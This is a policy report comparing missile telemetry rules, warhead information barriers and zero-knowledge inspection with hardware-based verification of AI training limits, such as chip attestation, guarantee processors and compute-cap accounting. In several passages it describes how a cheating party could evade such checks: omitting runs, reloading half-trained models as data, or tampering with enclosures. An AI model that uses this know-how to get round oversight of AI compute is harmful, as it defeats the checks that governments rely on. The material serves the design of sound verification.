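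The Reagan administration called the encryption a serious violation, while the Soviet Union insisted it was within the permitted range. The Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT* described the encryption as a breach of two earlier agreements as well as SALT II. American officials conceded that deciding when encryption impeded verification was a "judgment call".

The Soviets encrypted telemetry most heavily on the SS-25, whose throw-weight was already in dispute. They described the missile as a permitted modernisation of the 1960s SS-13. The United States estimated that its throw-weight was 50% above the SS-13's, ten times the permitted variation. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, replied that the Americans had underestimated the old missile's throw-weight and overestimated the new one's. The Soviet Union would not publish either figure, so the United States had to rely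 on its own observations of test flights and whatever telemetry it could read. When President Reagan announced in 1986 that the United States would exceed SALT II's numerical limits, he cited two Soviet violations, the SS-25 and the encryption.

### START replaced the purpose with a list

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the two countries signed in 1991, reversed the default. Article X required the tester to make measurements on board the missile and "broadcast all telemetric information obtained from such measurements". It banned encryption, jamming, narrow beams that only the tester's stations could receive, and encapsulation (storing measurements in a capsule for later recovery instead of broadcasting them). A Verifier no longer had to explain why it needed a channel, because nearly all channels were open.

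The *Protocol on Telemetric Information* also required the tester to deliver tapes of all the telemetry within 65 days of each flight, along with the information needed to interpret them. The original deadline was 50 days, and the parties extended it through a joint commission that could change technical details without formally amending the treaty. A separate annex, the U.S. State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information*, barred the recipient from publishing what it received.

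A tape of unlabelled numbers is nearly useless, so the protocol specified what the tester had to explain. For everything broadcast from outside the reentry vehicles, it had to describe the format: how many bits made up a word, how many words made up a frame, where each item was located and how the equipment had encoded it. But it had to give the names of measurements, and the formulas for converting them into physical values, only where the recipient needed them to determine

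- the acceleration of the missile's stages and release mechanism,
- the times at which these separated, and
- the times at which the missile commanded and carried out the release of reentry vehicles.

The recipient could therefore read every number in the format description but learned the meaning of only a few. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, the other items could be labeled with only a designator, without a name or description. The named measurements corresponded to what START limited, throw-weight and warheads, so asking for them revealed almost nothing about American antennas.

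The treaty did not require any particular measurement, so a tester might have tried to avoid disclosure by not measuring acceleration. The protocol prevented this by requiring a separate acceleration profile for every flight, based on the tester's engineers' estimates if it had no relevant measurements. The profile had to give at least five values a second, with a precision better than a tenth of a metre per second squared. At that precision, the 2,000-kilogram estimate in the earlier example would be off by only about 4 kilograms, provided the analyst knew the thrust.

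The two sides also made sure they could play each other's tapes. The protocol gave each side 120 days from signature to demonstrate its tapes and playback machines. The other side could acquire the machines, along with training and spare parts. After demonstrations in Washington in August 1992 and Moscow in January 1993, the parties agreed that each would deliver and install playback equipment for the other at its own expense. If a recipient found a tape incomplete or unreadable, it could notify the tester, which had 30 days to explain the problem or, if possible, send a new copy.

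START allowed some secrecy, within numerical limits. A party could encrypt telemetry from missile types that it no longer used, and from at most two flights a year of one existing type. It had to say which existing type it had chosen and could not switch until it retired that missile. Even then, it could encrypt only data about the front section, and only after that section had separated from the rest of the missile. A party could encapsulate measurements on a reentry vehicle during descent, while hot, electrically charged gas blocked radio signals. The United States could encapsulate these measurements throughout the flight of its older Minuteman II, because redesigning the missile would have been difficult and expensive.

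START was therefore more precise than SALT II and demanded far more disclosure. Its success can't be credited to drafting alone, because it followed a change in Soviet policy that had also made on-site inspection possible. The Congressional Research Service notes that both sides gained a better general understanding of each other's missiles, which may have eased suspicions and prevented worst-case assumptions but went beyond what they needed to check the limits.

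### New START kept a small exchange it did not need

When the two countries negotiated a replacement in 2009 and 2010, Russia strongly resisted sharing telemetry. It argued that the obligation was unequal, because Russia was developing new missiles while the United States only occasionally tested old ones. The same rule would have given the Americans more new information than it gave the Russians.

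The United States also needed the data less. New START did not limit throw-weight, and it counted the reentry vehicles mounted on each missile instead of assigning each missile type a number based on its tests. Inspectors could choose a missile at a base and count its reentry vehicles. Robert Gates, the US defence secretary, said that the United States did not need telemetry to verify the treaty. The parties still agreed to exchange a small amount of telemetry for the sake of transparency.

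| | START (1991) | New START (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Flights covered | Nearly all test flights | An equal number of launches for each side, at most five a year |
| Encryption | Banned, with listed exceptions | Allowed on any launch that the tester does not intend to offer for exchange |
| Part of the flight | All telemetry broadcast | From first-stage ignition to the command separating the release mechanism |
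| Measurements to identify by name | Those showing acceleration, separations and warhead releases | The separation command |
| Data originating in reentry vehicles | On the tapes, without an explanation of the format | Excluded |

The new limits on the content of shared telemetry come from New START's *Annex on Telemetric Information* and from *Agreement Number 2*, which the treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission adopted in 2012. Recordings normally ended at the command to separate the release mechanism, before it began to drop reentry vehicles, so the recipient could no longer use them to count warheads.

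The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs* set the telemetry exchange at one launch per side every year from 2012 to 2019, a fifth of the maximum.

Critics thought this was far too little. The Daily Signal predicted that Russia would hand over data on its ageing missiles and encrypt the tests of its new ones, and the annex did let each country decide which of its launches to consider for exchange. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied that the reasons START had needed telemetry no longer applied, and that any exchange was a gain for transparency. The defenders were right about verification, because New START had no throw-weight limit for the data to check. But the critics had identified a real loss of intelligence about future Russian missiles, which could matter to the next treaty.

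Russia announced in February 2023 that it was suspending New START, and it refused to meet in the treaty's commission. The treaty required the parties to agree each year on how many launches to exchange telemetry for, so without a meeting there was no agreed exchange to carry out. Inside Defense reported that the State Department said the United States would not provide telemetry unilaterally. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) confirms that no exchange took place in 2024. The obligation to exchange telemetry ended when the treaty expired in February 2026.

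The same report supports Gates's judgment. The State Department could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads throughout 2024. It said this was because Russia was close to the limit and the United States had lost inspections, data updates and notifications. It recorded the failure to discuss telemetry as a separate violation, but did not list telemetry among the lost means of checking the warhead limit.

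### Writing the rules for computing records

A treaty on AI could easily repeat the mistake in SALT II. Suppose it let companies keep their chip records private "except where this impedes verification", and a Verifier suspected a data centre of training a forbidden model at night. To demand the records for one hall between midnight and four, the Verifier would have to explain why. The Prover might then work out that a satellite had detected extra heat, or that an employee had informed the Verifier.

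The treaty could require every large site to report the same list of items every month, such as chip counts and chip-hours. A routine request would then reveal nothing about what the Verifier already suspected. However, a Prover may use the list to look for a violation that the listed items wouldn't reveal. AI hardware also changes faster than missiles do, so the parties would need something like START's joint commission, with the power to update technical details but not the limits themselves.

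The parties would also have to agree on the format before the first report. They would need to decide whether the time a chip sits idle waiting for data counts towards its chip-hours, and whether calculations on 8-bit numbers count the same as those on 16-bit numbers, which take many AI chips about twice as long. Otherwise, two honest engineers could report very different totals. New START required a tester that changed its recording format to supply a test recording, so that the recipient could check that the description of the new format was adequate. An AI treaty could similarly require sample logs and a program for reading them that both sides had examined.

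An AI treaty could usefully adopt START's approach to labelling data. A company could describe the format of a whole log but identify only the fields that go into the agreed calculation. Handing over all the raw numbers, as START did, would be dangerous, because even without labels they might let a skilled analyst recognise a training method from its pattern of activity. It would be safer for the company to commit to the full log and open only the parts a check required. Reporting coarser figures would reduce the disclosure further.

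Under New START, each side picked which of its own launches to share telemetry from. This did little harm because the exchange was mainly for building confidence. But a Prover that picked which training runs to open would naturally pick lawful ones, and the sampling formula from the first section would no longer apply. The runs therefore have to be chosen by the Verifier or by a random process that neither side controls. An AI treaty should also set a minimum number of checks that applies even when its commission does not meet. A party could still refuse, but refusing would clearly violate a stated duty.

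The disclosure list should include only the data needed to check the treaty's limits. New START followed this principle when it dropped the throw-weight limit and the data that went with it. If the parties want to exchange extra information to build trust, they can put it in a separate schedule, so that a dispute over it does not cast doubt on the checks used to decide compliance.

### What radio signals allowed and chips do not

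These drafting lessons carry over to AI treaties better than the method of checking does, because telemetry was broadcast. The Verifier could record the signals itself and compare them with the tapes it received later. New START was designed around this comparison. A tester had to announce the radio frequencies in advance for any launch it was considering for exchange. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that this helped the recipient confirm that the recordings matched the broadcast.

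Chips run inside a building, so an outsider can estimate the power supply and see the cooling equipment but cannot record the calculations and compare them with a log. A commitment would not expose a log that was false from the start. Any independent record would have to come from equipment inside the site that both the Prover and the Verifier trust.

Another difference is that missile testers revealed their telemetry unless they took steps to hide it, so a ban on encryption was enough to make the data available. Banning concealment would achieve very little for AI, because a data centre reveals almost nothing by default. An AI treaty would have to require the Prover to create records, keep them and submit them to a check. Missile tests are also hard to leave off a list because radar and satellites can detect them. A large data centre can run thousands of separate jobs in a day, and an outsider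 would not notice if one were missing from the list.

Equipment inside declared sites could let the Verifier check them without revealing what it knows about them, because the checks would be routine. This would not help with undeclared sites. If the Verifier accuses a state of hiding a data centre and names the building, the state learns that its concealment has failed and might work out how.

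## How warhead inspectors learned to see only pass or fail

Missile treaties can rely on inspectors to count launchers, but a warhead in storage has no launcher. To verify that a country was dismantling its warheads, inspectors would have to confirm that each object entering the workshop was a real warhead, because the owner could take apart a dummy and hide the weapon. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) note in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that no state has yet tried this under an arms-control agreement with another. But researchers have been designing equipment for it since the 1980s, and their problem resembles the one inside a data centre because both require checking something secret on its owner's premises and releasing only a verdict. Here the Prover is the country that owns the warhead, and the Verifier sends the inspectors.

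### Why a warhead's radiation is secret

Plutonium and uranium give off gamma rays, and each isotope (a form of an element with a particular atomic mass) emits them at its own energies. A detector that sorts the rays by energy produces a spectrum, a graph whose peaks show which isotopes are present. An expert could also use the peaks to estimate how pure the plutonium is, how much there is and what surrounds it.

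Warhead designs are military secrets, and many experts argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids disclosing them. In 1989 the Soviet Union let independent American scientists measure the gamma spectrum of one of its warheads. Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt (2026) write in *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* that the publications that followed are probably still the most precise public account of how a real nuclear weapon is built.

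An information barrier measures something secret and shows inspectors only a pass or fail result. A detector next to a closed warhead container records the radiation and sends its signals to a processor in a sealed case. The processor compares the measurements with an agreed standard, turns on a green or red light, and erases the data.

The standard can be an attribute, such as "at least 2 kilograms of plutonium". An attribute is harmless to store, but the Prover can see from it exactly how to cheat. It could remove a kilogram from a 3.5-kilogram core and still get a green light. The standard can also be a template, a stored measurement of a reference warhead that the new object has to match. Inspectors can detect the missing kilogram with a template, but the template is itself secret, and they have to believe that the reference warhead was real.

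### Two machines that hid the measurement

Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York built one of the first information barriers, CIVET (Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology), in the early 1990s. Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues (2001) describe it in *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements*. A germanium detector fed a single custom circuit board with no operating system. Its only memory was on four removable cards:

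- The first card held the program.
- The second came from the Verifier and held a check code for every word of the program.
- The third held the template, under the Prover's control, and the board needed data from the Verifier's card to find its way around it.
- The fourth was working memory, which lost its contents when the power went off.

The board compared each instruction with the Verifier's check code before running it, and stopped if the two did not match. A Prover that secretly changed the program would have halted the machine.

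Russian specialists studied the design and listed ways to defeat such a system. A part that looked like a capacitor might be a memory chip recording the spectrum. The Prover could irradiate the detector through a wall, or attach a radioactive label to a dummy to trigger hidden software that would turn on the green light. The specialists' countermeasures were often simple, such as measuring the voltage with the power off to find a concealed battery.

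Sandia National Laboratories took a different approach to isolation in its *Trusted Radiation Identification System*, or TRIS, described in a paper of that name (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001). Its steel case contained two identical computers. The "red" one handled the secret measurements, and the "black" one communicated with a keypad and small screen. A steel plate about a centimetre thick separated them, and they exchanged light signals through pinholes. During a measurement, only whole-number codes could cross, and each code made the black computer display a fixed message. The black computer never had the radiation spectrum, so a fault in that computer could not reveal it.

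TRIS reduced each spectrum to 17 numbers and compared them with the template. It squared each difference, divided it by the variance expected from random error and normal variation between warheads, and averaged the results. An average near 1 meant the differences were about as large as expected. TRIS accepted anything below 4, so an object could pass with differences typically almost twice the expected size. The test needed some tolerance because genuine warheads of the same type are never identical, but a cheat could try to stay within it.

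The computer also signed the template digitally with a key generated from random numbers supplied by both sides, so neither side could forge a template alone. To check the software, inspectors could have TRIS hash its own program and compare the result with one from an identical machine they trusted. But when Sandia designed a successor, *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)*, it acknowledged that the original's unit for sorting gamma rays was outside the protected case and that one logic chip held data the software check did not cover. Sandia has kept the red and black computers through a third version, which Hamel, Hammon and colleagues (2024) presented in *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)*.

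### Rehearsing an inspection in Norway

The United Kingdom and Norway began a joint project in 2007 to find out how a device that shows inspectors only pass or fail would work in a real inspection. They swapped roles for the exercises, so Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played "Torland", a nuclear state dismantling its "Odin" bombs. The United Kingdom played the inspectors from "Luvania", a country without nuclear weapons. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for plutonium so that nobody could learn real weapon secrets.

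The two countries agreed on a single design for an information barrier, and each built a prototype. A green light meant the container held the declared material, and a red light meant it held too little or none. In June 2009 the inspectors followed an Odin bomb through several days of dismantling and used the barrier four times, getting a green light each time. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) reported that the inspectors were highly confident that the declared objects had gone through the declared process.

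However, the inspectors could not confirm that the object was an Odin bomb, or even a nuclear weapon. Plutonium in a container is consistent with a warhead, but a Prover could put plutonium in a dummy. The two governments called this the "initialisation problem", and documents with serial numbers and dates only partly compensated for it.

The participants' confidence is weak evidence that the inspection was secure. Some seals peeled off the painted walls. At times the inspectors outnumbered their hosts and could have taken measurements unsupervised. The teams only pretended to check the equipment for tampering. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* describes a similar American-British exercise in 2010 and 2011, in which such confidence was easy to disrupt.

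### Detectors that never record the secret

An information barrier contains the secret measurement, so both sides have to examine every part that handles it. Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed avoiding the measurement, first in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* and then in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Nature, 2014). They adapted the idea from the zero-knowledge proofs that cryptographers use for computations.

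In this scheme, a neutron beam passes through the object and hits a group of detectors. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the counts would normally form an image of the warhead. Before the inspection, the Prover privately loads the detectors with the complement of that image, meaning high counts where the warhead blocks many neutrons and low counts where it blocks few. A genuine warhead then brings every detector to the same total.

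Suppose the agreed total is 1,000 and the Prover presents a dummy that is too thin in the middle.

| Detector | Preloaded count | Added by a genuine warhead | Total | Added by the dummy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Middle | 350 | 650 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,150 |
| Right | 550 | 450 | 1,000 | 450 | 1,000 |

The inspectors can see all the totals. The genuine warhead gives three equal numbers that they could have predicted, so they learn nothing about its shape. Real counts fluctuate by about the square root of the total, here 32, so the dummy's excess of 150 would be hard to mistake for chance.

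The preload also has to come from a random process like the one in the measurement, so that the total fluctuates as 1,000 random counts would. If the Prover could set the left detector to exactly 700 every time, only the 300 neutrons from the warhead would vary, and the total would fluctuate by about 17 instead of 32. After enough repetitions, the inspectors could work out the 300 from the smaller fluctuations.

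A cheating Prover could preload a set of detectors to match the dummy, with 200 in the middle detector. To prevent this, the inspectors ask for two sets of detectors and decide at random which to use on the reference warhead and which on the object under inspection. If one set matches the dummy, there is a 50% chance that they will use it on the reference warhead and get an uneven result. Over five rounds with new detectors, the Prover's chance of escaping falls to 1 in 32. An uneven result also reveals something about the warhead, which helps deter cheating, but an honest Prover that misaligned its warhead could leak information in the same way.

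Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested the method in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*. Their detectors were seven tubes of gel in which neutrons produced visible bubbles, with no electronics to tamper with. Aluminium and steel cubes stood in for the warhead. The matching arrangement gave a flat result of about 1,200 bubbles per tube, within normal variation. Three of the four altered arrangements were clearly different. The fourth, with one aluminium cube in place of a steel one, gave a deviation that a genuine item would produce by chance 1.3% of the time, so a test limited to one false alarm in 100 would have passed it. The experiment used a single angle and no nuclear material, so it demonstrated the principle but not how well the method would work on warheads.

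Researchers at MIT hide the warhead's properties with an "encrypting foil", which contains some of the warhead's isotopes in amounts that only the Prover knows. The inspectors measure the reference warhead and the object being checked through the same foil and compare the results. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) reported the first laboratory tests.

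Kowitt and colleagues have combined a foil with an information barrier that has no digital processor or software. The barrier uses about 500 ordinary components, such as resistors and transistors, and only 15 of them handle the raw signal. The circuit counts neutrons in two windows of arrival time, one in which uranium-235 absorbs strongly and one in which it does not. The ratio of the counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for a depleted-uranium fake, a difference of six standard errors. This result comes from the two days when the neutron source was stable, and the team has not yet tested fakes with the right material in the wrong shape.

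Many single-number measurements can together reveal an object's structure. Fichtlscherer and colleagues simulated an X-ray measurement that returns one number per position, and reconstructed simple layered spheres from 1,030 noisy values. They assumed a known centre and left out the MIT scheme's encrypting foil, so they did not break that scheme. Still, a treaty should limit how many measurements inspectors can take of the same object.

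### Why one device can seldom satisfy both sides

Inspection equipment has to pass two tests, certification and authentication. In certification, the Prover satisfies itself that the device will not release secrets. In authentication, the Verifier satisfies itself that the device's pass/fail light reflects the object's true state.

Authentication and certification are each fairly easy alone, but *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) explains that each side wants to be the last to examine the device in private. Inspectors left alone with it could add a transmitter, and a Prover left alone with it could wire the light to stay green. The inspectors can't take the device apart after the visit because it might still hold secret data.

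MacArthur and colleagues propose that the two sides design the device together and the Prover certify several copies. The inspectors then choose one at random to use and at least one other to take home and dismantle. Suppose there are ten copies and the Prover has tampered with five. The chance that the inspectors use a bad copy and take home a good one is 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28%, the highest for any number of bad copies. If the inspectors take two copies home, the Prover's best chance falls to about 18%.

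This works only if dismantling a copy would reveal the tampering. Modern chips have millions of parts too small for X-ray imaging to resolve, so Kowitt and colleagues avoided them. Other researchers have proposed using 1980s computers, but somebody would still have to check the software. The 500-part circuit is much easier to inspect, although its designers have not settled how to authenticate the detector, cables and neutron source connected to it.

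The zero-knowledge method makes certification easier because there is no recorded image to protect. But in *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols*, Marleau (2015) asks how inspectors would know that a relevant measurement had taken place, since detectors exposed evenly to an empty beam would also give a flat result. Philippe and colleagues partly answer this by having both sides monitor the beam with their own instruments and letting the inspectors retest some of the detectors. They also suggest that the inspectors choose the reference warhead from a missile in service. This is a good partial solution to the initialisation problem, since a country that relies on its missiles for deterrence is unlikely to arm them with dummies.

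### What changes when the object is a data centre

Much of this engineering could be used to check AI chips. One computer could handle the secrets while another receives only agreed codes, and random selection could work for any equipment that comes in identical copies. Cankaya goes further, proposing that each side rely only on digital processors made in its own country. The only components both sides would have to trust are analog ones they can inspect. The secret records would go to an audit room, an isolated set of computers inside the Prover's site.

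Model weights are in one way easier to check than warheads, because they either match an approved hash or do not. The Verifier therefore needs no tolerance like the one in TRIS. But a hash works as a template only for an already approved model. Each new training run is different, so a limit on training has to use attributes, and the Prover will know exactly where the threshold is.

Checking AI chips also requires far more powerful equipment than checking warheads. A simple circuit can count neutrons, but confirming what an AI chip computed may require repeating part of the work on another AI chip, which neither side can fully inspect. Cankaya therefore separates the fast hardware that repeats the work from much simpler devices that control what leaves the room.

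A warhead also stays the same while inspectors measure it, and they can remove their equipment afterwards. A data centre's workload keeps changing for months, so the equipment has to stay in the Prover's building, which gives the Prover much longer to attack it. Cankaya doubts that seals alone could withstand a capable state and expects cameras, sensors or guards to monitor the equipment.

The number of checks is another problem. The inspectors in Norway used their barrier four times, but Cankaya expects an AI system to screen millions of pieces of work a day. If one check in 10,000 failed by accident, a million checks a day would produce 100 false red lights. Treating every red light as a violation would wreck the agreement, but dismissing them all as faults would let a cheat explain away real violations. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand on how to investigate red lights.

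A more recent warhead proposal, *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), is closer to this kind of continuous monitoring. Countries would issue a linked series of commitments for each warhead, update it several times a day, and prove mathematically that the declared stockpile obeys the treaty. As with an AI company's commitments to its computing records, the proofs cover only what the Prover declares, so inspectors would still have to check that a declared warhead was real.

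## Computing the verdict on or beside the AI chip

Since a commitment cannot show that a record was false from the start, one remedy is for the hardware to write the record itself while the work runs. The recording could rely on security features inside the AI chip, some of which are already on sale, or on a separate secure processor beside the chip, which so far exists only as designs and early prototypes.

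### From start-up to a signed result

On-chip checking begins at startup, when a small program fixed in the hardware checks the digital signature on the system software, the basic code that controls the chip from then on. If no approved party has signed the software, it does not load. Baker and colleagues treat this process, called secure boot, as the one indispensable feature for on-chip verification. With the right system software, a chip could keep records of its work whether or not its owner wanted it to.

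The chip also needs an identity. It holds a private key that its owner cannot read, and the manufacturer issues a certificate confirming that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip. NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, provides these certificates through an online service.

Attestation combines the software check with the chip's identity. The chip hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash, and the Verifier compares it with the hashes of approved software. The signed statement also includes a fresh random number from the Verifier, so the Prover can't reuse an old statement. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes the standard roles: an attester produces the evidence, a verifier checks it and a relying party acts on the result. Companies often let the chip vendor's online service check the evidence, but a rival state would want to check it itself.

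According to NVIDIA, attestation typically happens only once, at start-up, so it provides little evidence of what the chip does over the following months. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how EQTY Lab extends attestation beyond start-up. The hardware keys sign a record of the initial software along with a temporary key, which then signs all the code and data that the machine loads later. An auditor with the complete logs can check the signatures, but those logs contain the Prover's secrets.

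Confidential computing lets a program do the auditor's job. Each side releases the key to its encrypted data only to hardware that attests to running exactly the agreed test program, and that hardware signs the result. To limit what a hostile test could extract, Baker and colleagues suggest that the program could output only "pass" or "fail", and could let the Verifier run questions through the model without reading individual weights.

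A signed result can also describe training, for example by certifying that a particular model came from particular code and data. Baker and colleagues report that a limited version of such a certificate is already available as open-source software. It would be harder to ensure that a Prover shows every certificate, since it could present those for its lawful runs and delete the one for a forbidden run. They think a permanent form of secure boot might prevent this, but identifying weights and data that a Prover has disguised is still an unsolved problem.

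### What is on sale, and who holds the keys

NVIDIA's H100 was the first AI chip of its type to support confidential computing. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), NVIDIA offered early access to the feature in July 2023 and general access in February 2024, then released an update for the newer Blackwell chips in August 2025. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* also list the H20 and H800, which the company designed for the Chinese market, so some chips in China have the feature too.

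The early versions protected very small systems. One mode in the release notes allows a single AI chip per protected environment, whereas a frontier training run uses thousands. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (April 2026) described governance based on such hardware as workable for smaller models but not yet for frontier systems. NVIDIA's latest product, the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, narrows the gap. It extends confidential computing across 72 AI chips and 36 general-purpose processors, according to NVIDIA, and is now in full production. A run on 10,000 chips would still need 139 of these racks, and the protection would have to cover the traffic between them.

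Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, describes the existing tools as a patchwork. Extending them to a whole data centre, with tamper-evident cameras and controlled access, would take research. It would also take precise standards, because states cannot write an agreement about an undefined feature.

All of these products require the Verifier to trust the vendor. Whoever holds the root keys, from which all the other certificates derive, could certify a fake chip or approve system software that produces false records. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that NVIDIA's system also needs a protected processor from a company such as Intel or AMD, so the Verifier has to trust that company too.

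Under a US-China treaty, China would have to rely on American companies for evidence about American data centres. The United States would have the same problem with Huawei. Baker and colleagues list Huawei among the companies that have built or announced versions of confidential computing. They suggest that a chosen Verifier could approve system software instead of the vendor. That would reassure the Verifier, but a Prover would be unlikely to want a rival deciding what software its chips can run.

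### A trial with stand-ins for the secrets

In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report what they believe was the first practical test of confidential computing on H100s for an AI evaluation between two organisations. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined ran the test in 2024. GPT-2, a small public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret model, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the Institute's confidential test.

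Each organisation kept its item, either the model or the questions, on its own servers and provided a made-up substitute in the same format. A researcher could write the test program using only the substitutes, and both organisations then reviewed and signed the code. The test ran on a protected machine in Microsoft's cloud, with an H100 and an AMD processor. The machine received the model and the questions over encrypted links, ran the test and sent the result to the researcher who had started it. It then deleted the remaining data and shut down.

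The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the participants spent the rest agreeing on what to run. Rival states would presumably take much longer to agree on their first test program, though they could reuse it.

The outside researcher learned the result without direct access to the weights or the real questions, but could see the model's entire architecture, which a company would normally keep secret. The participants also had to deal with many technical details about the machine's security, and some wanted something as simple as the padlock icon in a web browser.

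The pilot showed that two cooperative organisations can agree on a confidential test and run it. It is weak evidence that rivals could do the same, because nobody tried to cheat, the secrets were not real, and NVIDIA and Microsoft ran the attestation services. Trask and colleagues warn that larger clusters could leak information through the timing of messages between chips. Advances in 2026 have come mainly in products such as the Vera Rubin rack. A useful next trial would have an evaluator from another country test a real frontier model on one of these products.

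### A guarantee processor beside the chip

Tightening the security of an AI chip may make it slower or delay its release, and the company usually cannot repair flaws in the hardware after manufacture. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, avoid some of these problems by moving the checks to a separate device. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing one or more AI chips in an enclosure with a guarantee processor, which checks the chips' work against agreed rules. The guarantee processor would be much simpler than an AI chip, and its designers could publish its whole design without revealing the AI chip's trade secrets.

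In the strongest version, all data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor. It can therefore record which chips exchange data and encrypt the data so that only approved chips can read them. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting an H100's fast links to neighbouring chips would take about 3% as much computing power as the chip has. The guarantee processor might also read the chip's memory, performance counters and power use. The guarantee processor could repeat a random sample of the declared calculations to check that the chip did them. A Blackwell chip has 192 main computing units, so a processor that could keep up with one of them would need only about 1/192 as much computing power as the chip.

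A modified network card could serve as an early version, because data centres can replace these cards without replacing the AI chips. No version can show whether someone using a model to find security flaws in a program plans to repair or exploit them.

The enclosure guards the equipment against tampering by its owner. A tamper-evident enclosure shows signs of a break-in that inspectors can find later. A tamper-responsive one has sensors, such as a fine mesh of wires in its walls, and erases the secret keys when somebody cuts through. It could also destroy the AI chip. Tamper evidence is enough for reporting violations, but preventing them requires a tamper-responsive enclosure, because a Prover ready to break the treaty openly could otherwise remove the guarantee processor and keep using the chip. Either kind of enclosure must release up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip without leaving an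 opening for a probe.

### Checking a compute cap

Suppose a treaty limits each training run to 10^26 operations. A company trains a model on 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, so the total is

10,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations,

or 31% of the cap. Petrie and Aarne describe how guarantee processors could add up this total without counting any work twice:

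1. Each chip restarts with an empty memory. Its guarantee processor creates a new session number and sets that session's count to zero.
2. The count rises as the chip works.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, its guarantee processor attaches a log of every session that could have contributed to the data, with a count for each.
4. The receiving guarantee processor adds any new sessions to its own log. If a session is already there, it keeps the higher count.

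For example, chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add its own 2,000 again and get 5,000. With a separate entry for each chip, A's log contains 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000.

At the end of the 90-day run, the log attached to the finished weights has 10,000 entries, each covering about 3.1 × 10^21 operations. Each entry is 28 bytes, so the log takes up about 280 kilobytes. Because the log travels with the data, it ties the count to this model. The count includes all work that could have influenced the weights, so if a chip served customers earlier in the same session, that work counts too. The company can avoid this by restarting its chips between jobs.

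A Prover might try to restart the count by saving a half-trained model and reloading it as "training data". Petrie and Aarne therefore propose that the guarantee processors hash and log all data from outside. For large amounts of data, either an auditor would have to confirm the source or the Prover would have to show that the data had existed for some months. They calculate that, with a three-month delay after each run at the cap, reaching 10^27 operations this way would take at least 30 months.

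In this example, the Verifier only needs to establish that no more than 10,000 chips took part, for no more than 90 days, and that the model started from new weights. It doesn't need an exact count of operations, because even if every chip had run at a theoretical peak of 10^15 operations a second, the total would be 7.8 × 10^25, which is below the cap. Simpler equipment might be enough for these checks, leaving the full count for runs closer to the limit.

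The guarantee processors then compare the sum with 10^26 and sign a short message, such as "below cap, 31 March", together with a hash of the weights and the version of the rule. Petrie and Aarne would also allow a signed copy of the detailed log to be attached to exported data, so that later users can combine counts correctly. The Verifier should not receive that log, because it would reveal the number of chips and how heavily each one was used. The guarantee processors can encrypt the log when they send it to each other.

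The signed message still reveals more than "below cap". Its date suggests when a training run ended. The hash lets the Verifier recognise the same model in a later message, and the signing key may identify a site. If each chip signed separately, the Verifier could count the signatures and learn that there were 10,000 chips. The company could hide most of this by using one key for all its sites and sending one message every month that covers all its runs together, whether or not it had finished a run.

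To support such a message, the guarantee processors have to account for all the chips' time, which Petrie and colleagues call compute accounting. Otherwise, the company could leave out a forbidden run. The 10,000 chips provide 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the recorded jobs and idle time add up to 21.5 million, the missing 100,000 chip-hours could hide about 1.4 × 10^23 operations, or 0.14% of the cap. The treaty could tolerate a gap that small to allow for broken chips and lost records.

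### Reporting a violation or blocking it

A guarantee processor could report that a run had crossed the cap, or it could stop the chips before the run reached it. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, argue for blocking because a dangerous model could do catastrophic harm before any penalty took effect. Blocking can also reveal less, since a chip that cannot break the rule may not need to report anything.

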